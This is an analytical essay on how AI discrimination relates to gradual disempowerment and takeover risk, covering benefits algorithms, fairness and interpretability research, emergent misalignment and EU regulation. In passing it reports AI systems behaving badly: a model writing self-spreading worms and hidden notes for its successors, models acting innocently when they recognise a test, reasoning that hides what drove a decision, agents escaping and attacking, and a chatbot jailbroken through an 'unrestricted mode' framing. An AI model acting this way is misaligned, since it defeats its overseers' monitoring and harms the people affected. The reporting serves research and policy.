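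Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Fragile markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Discrimination plays a small part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She includes it in her list of AI's social risks, but in the scenario it appears only as discriminatory profiling, under rights infringement. Without it, the attackers could still black out three continents. She acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. The scenario therefore shows how some present harms might contribute to a catastrophe, but not what discrimination would add. Discrimination might contribute by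 eroding trust, since people whom the authorities had wrongly accused or arrested might ignore official advice in an emergency, but she doesn't develop that argument.

In her MISTER scenario, institutions also break down, whereas in gradual disempowerment they no longer depend on people but may work as well as ever.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Permanence is the weakest step in her argument, though she also allows for a more modest version in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that isn't existential.

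She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, but regards the complexity as an advantage because it is more realistic than the paperclip story and can guide regulators' monitoring. She proposes central control over the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Those bodies would need to know how much damage is dangerous, but she leaves those thresholds to later work. She compares AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect wherever it comes from. Harms as different as a wrongful arrest and a deepfake have no common unit, so people can describe almost any harm as a step towards extinction.

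*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for harms that build up through everyday use of AI, even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. It argues that these harms deserve sustained attention, just as existential risks do. This claim is more modest than saying that the harms could lead to extinction, and it is easier to defend because they can matter even if they don't.

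AI ethics researchers may not want the importance of discrimination to depend on how much it contributes to a collapse. If discrimination matters mainly because it weakens society's resilience, the most urgent cases are those that anger large or powerful groups. An injustice to a small group that everyone ignores would be among the least urgent, even though it might be the greater wrong.

Wealth inequality is a more direct route to disempowerment. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that AI development driven by private investors moves income from workers to owners of capital, who can then outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. This could help a few people to rule. But the argument is about wealth, and would hold equally well in a country where each racial group's share of billionaires matched its share of the population.

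### Power as the common element

In a 2020 *Nature* essay, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged readers to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. According to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Kalluri argued that genuine ethical work brings material change to the most marginalised people and shifts power to them from the most powerful.

*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) explains that a program can pass common fairness tests without reducing inequality or changing who holds power. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose work is worth more than the wage, and has software that predicts this perfectly. In one group 60% of applicants qualify, and in another, which had worse schools, 30% do. The software makes no mistakes, so its error rates are the same for both groups and everyone hired is qualified.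 Yet applicants from the first group are twice as likely to get a job, and the employer alone decided that the software should maximise profit. Kasy and Abebe therefore ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective.

Medicare, the American health programme, has for example used an AI program called WISeR in six states since January 2026 to screen certain services that doctors order. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, the contractors who run WISeR receive a share of the savings from their denials. Even if an auditor found that WISeR denied care to Black and white patients at the same rate, the contractors would still have an incentive to deny it.

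Kasy and Abebe also suggest inferring power from decisions, by working out whose welfare a decision-maker must value most for those decisions to make sense. Suppose an agency will spend €100 to spare someone in group A a loss of €200, but won't spend it to spare someone in group B a loss of €500. It treats a euro lost in group A as at least 2.5 times as important as a euro lost in group B. This method could reveal favouritism that a fairness metric misses. It wouldn't detect every loss of power, though, because a benevolent dictator could give everyone's welfare equal weight and still let nobody vote.

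*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) tries to bring Kalluri's question into companies. It recommends teaching product managers how power imbalances cause harm, partly because "bias" has so many mathematical definitions that engineers may find the word unworkable. It also encourages staff to discuss what their company is unwilling to do. Such discussions might improve a product, but the company still makes the decision.

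Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who changed his mind about the distraction claim, now thinks that the focus on fairness has been too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, would be just if it had no racial disparity. It might still be unjust, because jailing people for crimes they haven't committed may wrong all of them, and defendants of any race may be unable to challenge the score. A fairness metric can't resolve either objection.

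A more ambitious argument is that concentrated power underlies every major harm from AI. On this view, a few companies impose risks on everyone else without asking, whether today's models are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. If so, people who fear discrimination and people who fear extinction should join forces to restrain those companies.

The concentration of power in a few AI companies doesn't fully explain either discrimination or disempowerment, however. The Dutch student grants algorithm consisted of a few fixed rules, and it didn't take a powerful AI company to make it discriminate. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, competition pushes firms and states to replace people, so splitting one large AI company into ten rivals might make the problem worse. Even a well-regulated laboratory could lose control of a system through a technical mistake.

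A lack of accountability is a better candidate for the common cause. An organisation is accountable if the people it affects can demand reasons, get a bad decision reversed and penalise those responsible. Accountability would have helped the Dutch parents, and it would make it harder for a company to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But it would only reduce the risk of a technical failure, not remove it. People who agree on the cause may still disagree about how tightly to restrict AI. Someone who expects AI to do moderate harm might think its benefits outweigh that harm once companies are held accountable, whereas someone who expects extinction would want development to stop.

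### How an agency could lose the ability to correct itself

A hypothetical benefits agency shows how discrimination and loss of control might be connected. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a year from people who qualify, half from group A and half from group B. It buys software that wrongly refuses 6% of group A and 10% of group B. It has 40 appeals officers, who can each hear 200 cases a year. For simplicity, every wrongly refused claimant appeals, and officers correct the mistake in every case they hear.

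| Stage | Wrong refusals in group A | Wrong refusals in group B | Corrected on appeal | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency automates its decisions | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 30 appeals officers leave | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The vendor equalises the error rates | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The remaining officers can no longer explain or reverse decisions | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

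A fairness audit could stop the process at the first stage. The auditor would find that the software fails group B more often, and the agency might abandon it, as Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model. Once the officers have left, equalising the error rates changes which people are harmed but doesn't reduce the number. Even if the vendor cut group B's error rate to 6%, 4,000 people a year would still wrongly go without benefits. They couldn't challenge the software under anti-discrimination law, because it would no longer discriminate.

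At that point, it would help to have a working appeals process with enough staff and the authority to overrule the software. Many AI ethics researchers want this too, so it is a fairness remedy in a broader sense. But Narayanan finds that institutions resist it more than they resist correcting statistical disparities, because it requires paying people, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate.

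Australia has already been through much of this process. In November 2025, its government began using an algorithm to decide how much support older people get at home. An assessor records a person's needs, and fixed rules then assign one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Being placed one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Assessors can't override the result even if they think it is clinically wrong.

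People can ask for a review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132 (59%). People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the algorithm's overall error rate is probably lower. But the reviews can't show how many people accepted a wrong result.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called for assessors to regain the power to override the algorithm, a power the health department had taken from them. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his finding that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He also found no meaningful public explanation of how the algorithm turns answers into a funding level, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm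 unfair*.

According to Hindustan Times, the government had gone against expert advice and removed the override because it wanted consistent results. Consistency is a kind of fairness, and human discretion can bring discrimination back. Narayanan describes how Kentucky gave its judges risk scores for setting bail. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas, so white defendants benefited more. An agency could therefore take power away from its staff to prevent discrimination. An appeals officer who must give written reasons, and whose decisions others can check, would be a safer remedy than unlimited discretion.

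Another Australian case shows that a system can treat everyone alike and still remove human judgement. In 2022 a new law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments, but officials didn't use it, and nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. By July 2024 it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 9,642 people, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that outside lawyers noticed the error only in September 2023, while advising on something else, and that the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. Comparing error rates between groups would not have revealed the problem, because the software denied everyone the same legal protection.

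The method has spread despite such failures. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* traces it from Robodebt, which automated welfare debt recovery with devastating results, to aged care and then to budgets for disabled people. The government plans to use an algorithm for those budgets too. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet validated it.

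Discrimination could speed up this spread if institutions first use such systems on people who have little power to object. Narayanan notes that employers often use automated personality tests on applicants for retail and call centre jobs, but rarely on the psychologists and software engineers who build the tests. By the time a method reaches people with more influence, it may be cheap and familiar. This is the most plausible version of the claim that discrimination helps to cause disempowerment, and the order of events in Australia fits it. But automation can also provoke resistance that stops it when it spreads to people with more influence. Within a year of the method reaching older people in Australia, 21 federal politicians from different parties demanded human oversight.

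None of these cases amounts to human disempowerment. Australian ministers can still restore the override, and the government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. In South Africa, the High Court went further in January 2025 and struck down the rules that authorised automated checks of applicants' bank accounts for a monthly grant of R370, about $23, for people with no income. The checks can count money that relatives send for a funeral as income, as Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) explains. The number of recipients had fallen from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*. The government appealed against the ruling, and judges heard the case in August 2026.

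The process would end in disempowerment only if people outside the agency also lost the ability to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that oversight boards might survive but struggle to exercise real control, because decisions could become too complex for people to review without more AI. The benefits cases show that officials can lose control of their own decisions, but they don't show that courts, parliaments and voters will become unable to control those officials.

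### Where the two harms come apart

A sudden AI takeover could happen without any earlier discrimination. The decisive catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes begins with one misaligned superintelligence, which a country with perfectly fair courts and employers could still build by mistake. Reducing discrimination would make such a takeover less likely only if it also made AI developers more careful, for example through a requirement to test their systems and answer for the results.

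Discrimination can also last a long time without humanity losing control of its future. South Africa's apartheid government denied Black people the vote for decades, and humans ran the system throughout. Black South Africans were disempowered as a group, and someone living under such a regime might see little difference between rule by hostile people and rule by machines. But other people still had the power to end apartheid, while no one could end machine rule if humans had permanently lost control.

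That difference gives people who care most about discrimination a reason to fear disempowerment, whichever of the three claims is true. The apartheid government depended on Black workers, whose strikes helped bring it down. A similar government that used AI to do the work and police the streets would have much less to fear from a strike.

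## Technical work that serves both concerns, and where safeguards conflict

Whether or not discrimination leads to disempowerment, the two concerns share an engineering problem. Developers train a language model on text and then on examples of good answers, rather than writing the rules it follows. They cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation or find out afterwards why it did it. An employer who wants unbiased hiring and a laboratory that wants its agents to stay inside a test environment both need more control over a model's behavior than developers now have.

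### Racist chatbots as failures of control

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from praising racism, using human feedback, in which raters judge the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more common. Users still got offensive or dangerous answers, for example by telling ChatGPT that it had an unrestricted mode. Alexander wrote that people could disagree about how much a racist chatbot matters and still worry that the leading companies could not control their products. He concluded that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that AI will kill them later "need to get on the same side right away".

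Alexander drew on an experiment by Redwood Research, which had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad answers to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. On that assumption, making failures a thousand times rarer would take about 60,000 examples, and some failures would remain. A company can accept those failures in a chatbot, but not in a system whose first serious failure would be a disaster.

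The analogy is imperfect because ChatGPT's users were trying to make it misbehave, whereas a takeover would involve AI acting against everyone's wishes. The chatbot Grok is a closer parallel. In 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, an episode described in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Grok's maker, xAI, had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Elon Musk said that he had tried changing Grok's instructions without success and that the problem lay deeper in the model. But the episode also resulted from xAI's choice to ask for something provocative.

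In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch, a researcher on existential risk, argued that work on fairness could help prevent extinction. Critch scored ten fields on how much they would help, giving fairness 6 out of 10 and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 8. Preference learning, which teaches AI what people want, got only 1, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and release them sooner.

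Critch scored fairness highly mainly for a political reason. A company can resist a public demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it, but this excuse becomes harder to use once researchers publish a method that works. Fairness research had thus made it more legitimate to demand things of AI companies. Critch also thought it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Critch stressed that the scores were entirely subjective, and rated fairness as far less neglected than in 2015. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, objected in the comments that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, for example when an industry has captured its regulator.

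### Editing bias out of a model

AI safety researchers study models' internal workings partly in the hope of catching deception, but the same methods can detect and reduce discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés and changed the names so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or white, male or female. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In this simple test, racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less for four models that anyone can download.

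Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points. Across all the tests, which included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Cutting the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

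In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or sex differed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

So Karvonen and Marks edited the models instead. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists over examples signalling one race and then over examples signalling the other. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u (of length 1) that tracks race. The product v·u measures how far a text lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit is:

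v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 4 on this scale and the other averages 2, the edit sets everyone to 3 and doesn't change the rest of the representation. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex throughout the four downloadable models. Gaps fell below 2.5 points and were usually under 1 point, even when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a college's alumni group. The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Making the edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model over the internet would need the vendor to do it.

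This is fairness work by people close to AI safety. Marks works at Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy supported Karvonen with a grant.

Their method requires researchers to guess which biases to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. For each feature, the system produces two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. If the feature doesn't matter, changes in the two directions should be about equally common.

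Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the system found known biases about race and sex as well as new ones about Spanish fluency and formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Other models disclosed such influences more often. In four of six tests, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned sex often enough that the system did not count the bias as hidden. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, so someone still has to judge whether an effect is unfair, since favoring fluent Spanish speakers is reasonable when hiring an interpreter, for example.

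*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models sometimes internally represented users from some groups as more expert than others, even when tests of the models' behaviour detected no bias. Changing the representation of expertise changed hiring rates and how technical the models' answers were, so these hidden differences can matter in practice.

Such results should worry AI safety researchers who hope to catch a dangerous agent by reading its reasoning, but how much depends on the task. A model can reject a résumé in one step and then write a respectable justification, but an agent planning a long cyberattack may need to write its plan down. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when the model needs it. Hiring is therefore a hard case for this kind of monitoring, and failure there does not prove that monitoring would fail against a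 takeover attempt.

### How narrow training can spread

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it bad in many other ways, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to kill a husband, or praised Nazi ideology. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, one of them about gender roles, while the original model gave none.

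The insecure code alone did not cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Bigotry and hostility to humanity may emerge together because both fit the character of someone who would give a user insecure code without saying so.

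The rate depends a lot on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that it was 6% on a broader set of 48. The model only talked about enslaving people, and its misbehaviour was scattered rather than directed at a goal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model would try to take over, but it is good evidence that developers cannot foresee what their training will teach.

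Nadaf looked for this character inside a model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an introduction describing the speaker as cautious. Comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases revealed a small set of directions, much as Karvonen and Marks had found one for race. Blocking those directions during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which would be a serious drawback for a developer who wanted to teach it something useful. Editing the model's parameters after training did not work.

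A small amount of further training may be enough to fix accidental cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. OpenAI, which did the research, proposes monitoring the relevant internal features as an early warning. Prevention has been less successful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose early training had made them better behaved were still susceptible to emergent misalignment when later trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

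In the follow-up most relevant to discrimination, the training data had nothing wrong with it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on 1,000 questions and answers about situations where choosing by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models about people, including fairness at work.

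| Model | Misaligned answers on gender equality, before | After | Misaligned answers on a general test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 1.8% |

All four models would have passed the general test that Betley and colleagues designed for emergent misalignment. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding examples about the specific problem did. A developer therefore has to think of sexism to find it or fix it, which is a practical reason for a safety team to include people who study discrimination. However, Bakman and colleagues built their examples to provoke the effect and tested only small models, so the size of the effect in a commercial product could be quite different.

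### Whose values a model learns

Better control raises the question of who gets to use it. In value learning, a system uses people's choices or ratings to work out what they want, instead of following a written list. Alexander pointed out that human feedback aligns a chatbot with whatever its raters reward. The raters' instructions can also conflict. For example, ChatGPT would not say that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded offensive.

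Averaging the ratings can erase a minority's opinion. Suppose raters choose between two answers, and 90% of the raters come from one group and 10% from another. If 60% of the larger group prefers the first answer and 95% of the smaller group prefers the second, the first wins by 54.5% to 45.5%. A model trained to give the winning answer will give it every time, although almost nobody in the smaller group prefers it.

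In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that tests should show whose values a model expresses instead of giving it a single score. Johnson compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in national surveys. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the answers from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. Another Google model gave different answers when the wording changed slightly, so it is risky to say that a model has any fixed set of values. A Dutch school could use the comparison to learn that a chatbot's answers don't match most Dutch people's opinions, but the comparison doesn't settle which country's values the developer should follow.

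Paul Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much this matters for survival. Commenting on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano argued that if developers can control what AI tries to do, it is less likely to do something nobody wants, and that existing firms, markets and governments could then use the aligned systems. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent could speed society towards disaster. He expected people to fight over what the agents were doing and whether they were fair, so he wanted systems to be transparent and "legibly fair" from the start.

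If Critch is right, fairness is part of what makes powerful AI safe. Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument, warning that people could lose influence even if every system obeyed its owner. But neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues establish how much visible fairness would reduce the danger. Christiano's point holds either way, since a system its developers can't control won't stay fair just because they want it to.

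### From model cards to system cards

AI safety has borrowed one of its main ways of reporting risks from AI ethics. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and six colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for, where people should not use it, and how well it works for different groups. Model cards would make breakdowns of performance by group, like the one in *Gender Shades*, a routine part of releasing a product.

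OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023 and credited model cards as an inspiration. The card covered stereotypes and unequal quality of service. It also described how outside evaluators, whose organisation later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic publishes similar documents. MIRI cites findings by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for later versions of itself.

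Audits changed when they moved from discrimination research to AI safety. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that were already on sale, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities does require cooperation, and the company can attach conditions, but the evaluator may find a danger before it reaches the public. Auditors of hiring products usually start later and see less of the system. They could use the access that safety evaluators get, and safety evaluators could use their independence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists transparency among the concerns the two fields share.

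Both kinds of test can also give false reassurance. The models in the hiring experiments looked fair until the prompt resembled real hiring, and MIRI cites research in which models recognised a test and behaved innocently to pass it. There is no evidence that the hiring models did this.

### Where safeguards conflict

A safeguard against one harm can cause another. Filters for toxic language are an early example. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that raters who labelled widely used training data for such filters had marked tweets in African American English as offensive much more often than other tweets. Filters trained on the data could be up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect, so better instructions would have reduced the problem.

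Filtering training data to keep a model from learning racist abuse can also remove much of what Black people write. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had removed every page containing a word on a list of banned terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

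Training language models against prejudice can also hide it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked what the writers were like, which jobs they might have, and whether a court should convict them. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, models trained with human feedback gave favourable descriptions. The training had improved what the models said about race but barely changed their judgements of people who used the dialect.

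Later work confirms that a model can pass a direct test for bias and fail an indirect one. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations in eight models that appeared unbiased when asked outright. But indirect clues can also help Black applicants, as membership of a historically Black college's alumni group did in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. A company that tests its model only with names or only with colleges could easily miss a penalty for dialect.

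The best evidence that alignment training itself can cause unequal treatment comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). The paper tested 29 models on 177 occupations and compared ten of the models with their versions from before alignment training.

| Applicant group | Human employers, in earlier experiments | Models after alignment training | Growth of the effect during that training |
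|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more | 413% |
| Female, compared with male | 4% more | 13% more | 396% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer | 152% |

An employer who replaced a typical human recruiter with one of these models would discriminate less against Black and disabled applicants and more against men. The rise in discrimination during training is less serious than it looks, because the models gave qualifications almost no weight beforehand, and near-random choices can't discriminate much. Training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty grew by less, so disabled applicants needed less extra education to offset it than before training.

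Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why disabled people fared worst. The safety training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose data is public, contained 40% fewer examples arguing for disabled people's equality than for racial equality. This is only a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that developers' choice of which prejudices to train against affects who benefits.

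This would be hard to fix by hiding disability from the model the way Karvonen and Marks hid race. American law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, and a system that cannot recognise a disability cannot help arrange them.

Refusals create another conflict. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but a model trained this way may refuse some people more often than others. In 2024 Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra found that GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user's biography suggested someone young, female or Asian American. The same year, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of factual questions when the user appeared to be a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when it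 had no information about the user.

Both models are old, and current ones may do better. The trade-off will remain, though, because stricter refusals also block more innocent people, just as a lower threshold in fraud software does. Developers need to check whether those people come disproportionately from one group. They can do this without weakening the safeguard by asking the same harmless questions on behalf of different users and comparing refusal rates.

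### What does not carry over

Removing bias from a model does not make it controllable. If OpenAI had removed every trace of race and sex from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would not have changed what led the agents to attack. A fairness audit would not have found the message board they used, either.

Control does not make a model fair either, because the methods described above can increase bias and misalignment as well as reduce them. Sara Hooker told Quanta Magazine (2025) that research on emergent misalignment had shown how effectively one can steer a model "toward whatever objective you want". When Nadaf added the reckless character to a model that had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. An employer with access to a model's internals could use the direction that tracks race to widen the gap between applicants instead of closing it.

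An honest employer or agency also has to decide what to use the model for. A model that did exactly what officials wanted would have helped the Dutch tax authority carry out its harsh policy towards parents more efficiently.

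## Laws for discrimination and laws for disempowerment

Legislators have used one kind of rule to govern whether an employer may use a model for a certain purpose, and another to govern whether a laboratory may build or release that model. A use-based rule imposes duties according to what a system does, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A capability-based rule imposes duties according to how powerful a model is, which legislators usually measure by how much computing went into training it.

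Suppose a small company trains a program to rank job applicants, using about 10¹⁷ calculations, which a laptop can do in roughly a day. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model that can write software and operate other programs, using 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. A use-based rule for hiring applies to the small program as soon as an employer installs it. The rule does not apply to the laboratory's model until somebody uses that model for hiring, even if the model could break into a power company's network. A capability-based rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations applies to the laboratory's model but not to the hiring program, which was trained with 100 million times fewer calculations than the threshold.

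Each trigger suits a different harm. A crude program can discriminate if an employer trusts it, so a regulator can learn very little about that risk from the program's size. A sudden takeover requires a highly capable model and could begin during testing, before anyone has decided what the model is for.

Gradual disempowerment fits neither trigger well, because it could come from millions of lawful decisions to replace people with ordinary software. Connecticut has at least begun to collect information by requiring employers, since October 1, 2026, to say in official mass layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

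Computing thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it. Lists of uses have gaps too, and a company can sell a general-purpose product without naming any use on the list.

### The European Union's AI Act

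The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit or deciding who gets public benefits. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The supplier of our hiring program will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the program so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to assign competent staff to oversee it.

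The capability-based rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

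Both kinds of rule apply when an employer uses the laboratory's model to rank applicants. By giving the model a high-risk purpose, the employer can take on a supplier's duties, even though it did not train the model and may be unable to correct it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the supplier of a high-risk system only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the supplier may have no duty to remove it, and the model's maker may not have one either.

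Both sets of rules were supposed to become enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models that day, but the EU had just postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. A system on the market by the first of those dates is exempt from the duties for listed uses unless someone substantially modifies it, so vendors have a reason to sell early and change little. Public authorities have until August 2030, so a benefits agency could run a model like the Dutch one for almost four more years without meeting these duties.

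The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. It does not mention any greater danger from powerful models. Companies can hardly prove that their software meets unfinished standards, so the delay is not good evidence that fear of disempowerment displaced concern about discrimination. But the delay left the EU enforcing only one of the two sets of rules, and applicants whom biased software rejects before 2028 will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

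The Omnibus also makes discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can't compare error rates for two ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each, but European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Act had made an exception only for suppliers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends the exception to organisations that use those systems and to makers of other AI, if the data is strictly necessary and they protect and promptly delete it. As Orrick notes, this permits them to look for bias but does not require them to.

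The capability-based rules are approaching their first test. In October 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The companies had volunteered documents about that summer's break-ins, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

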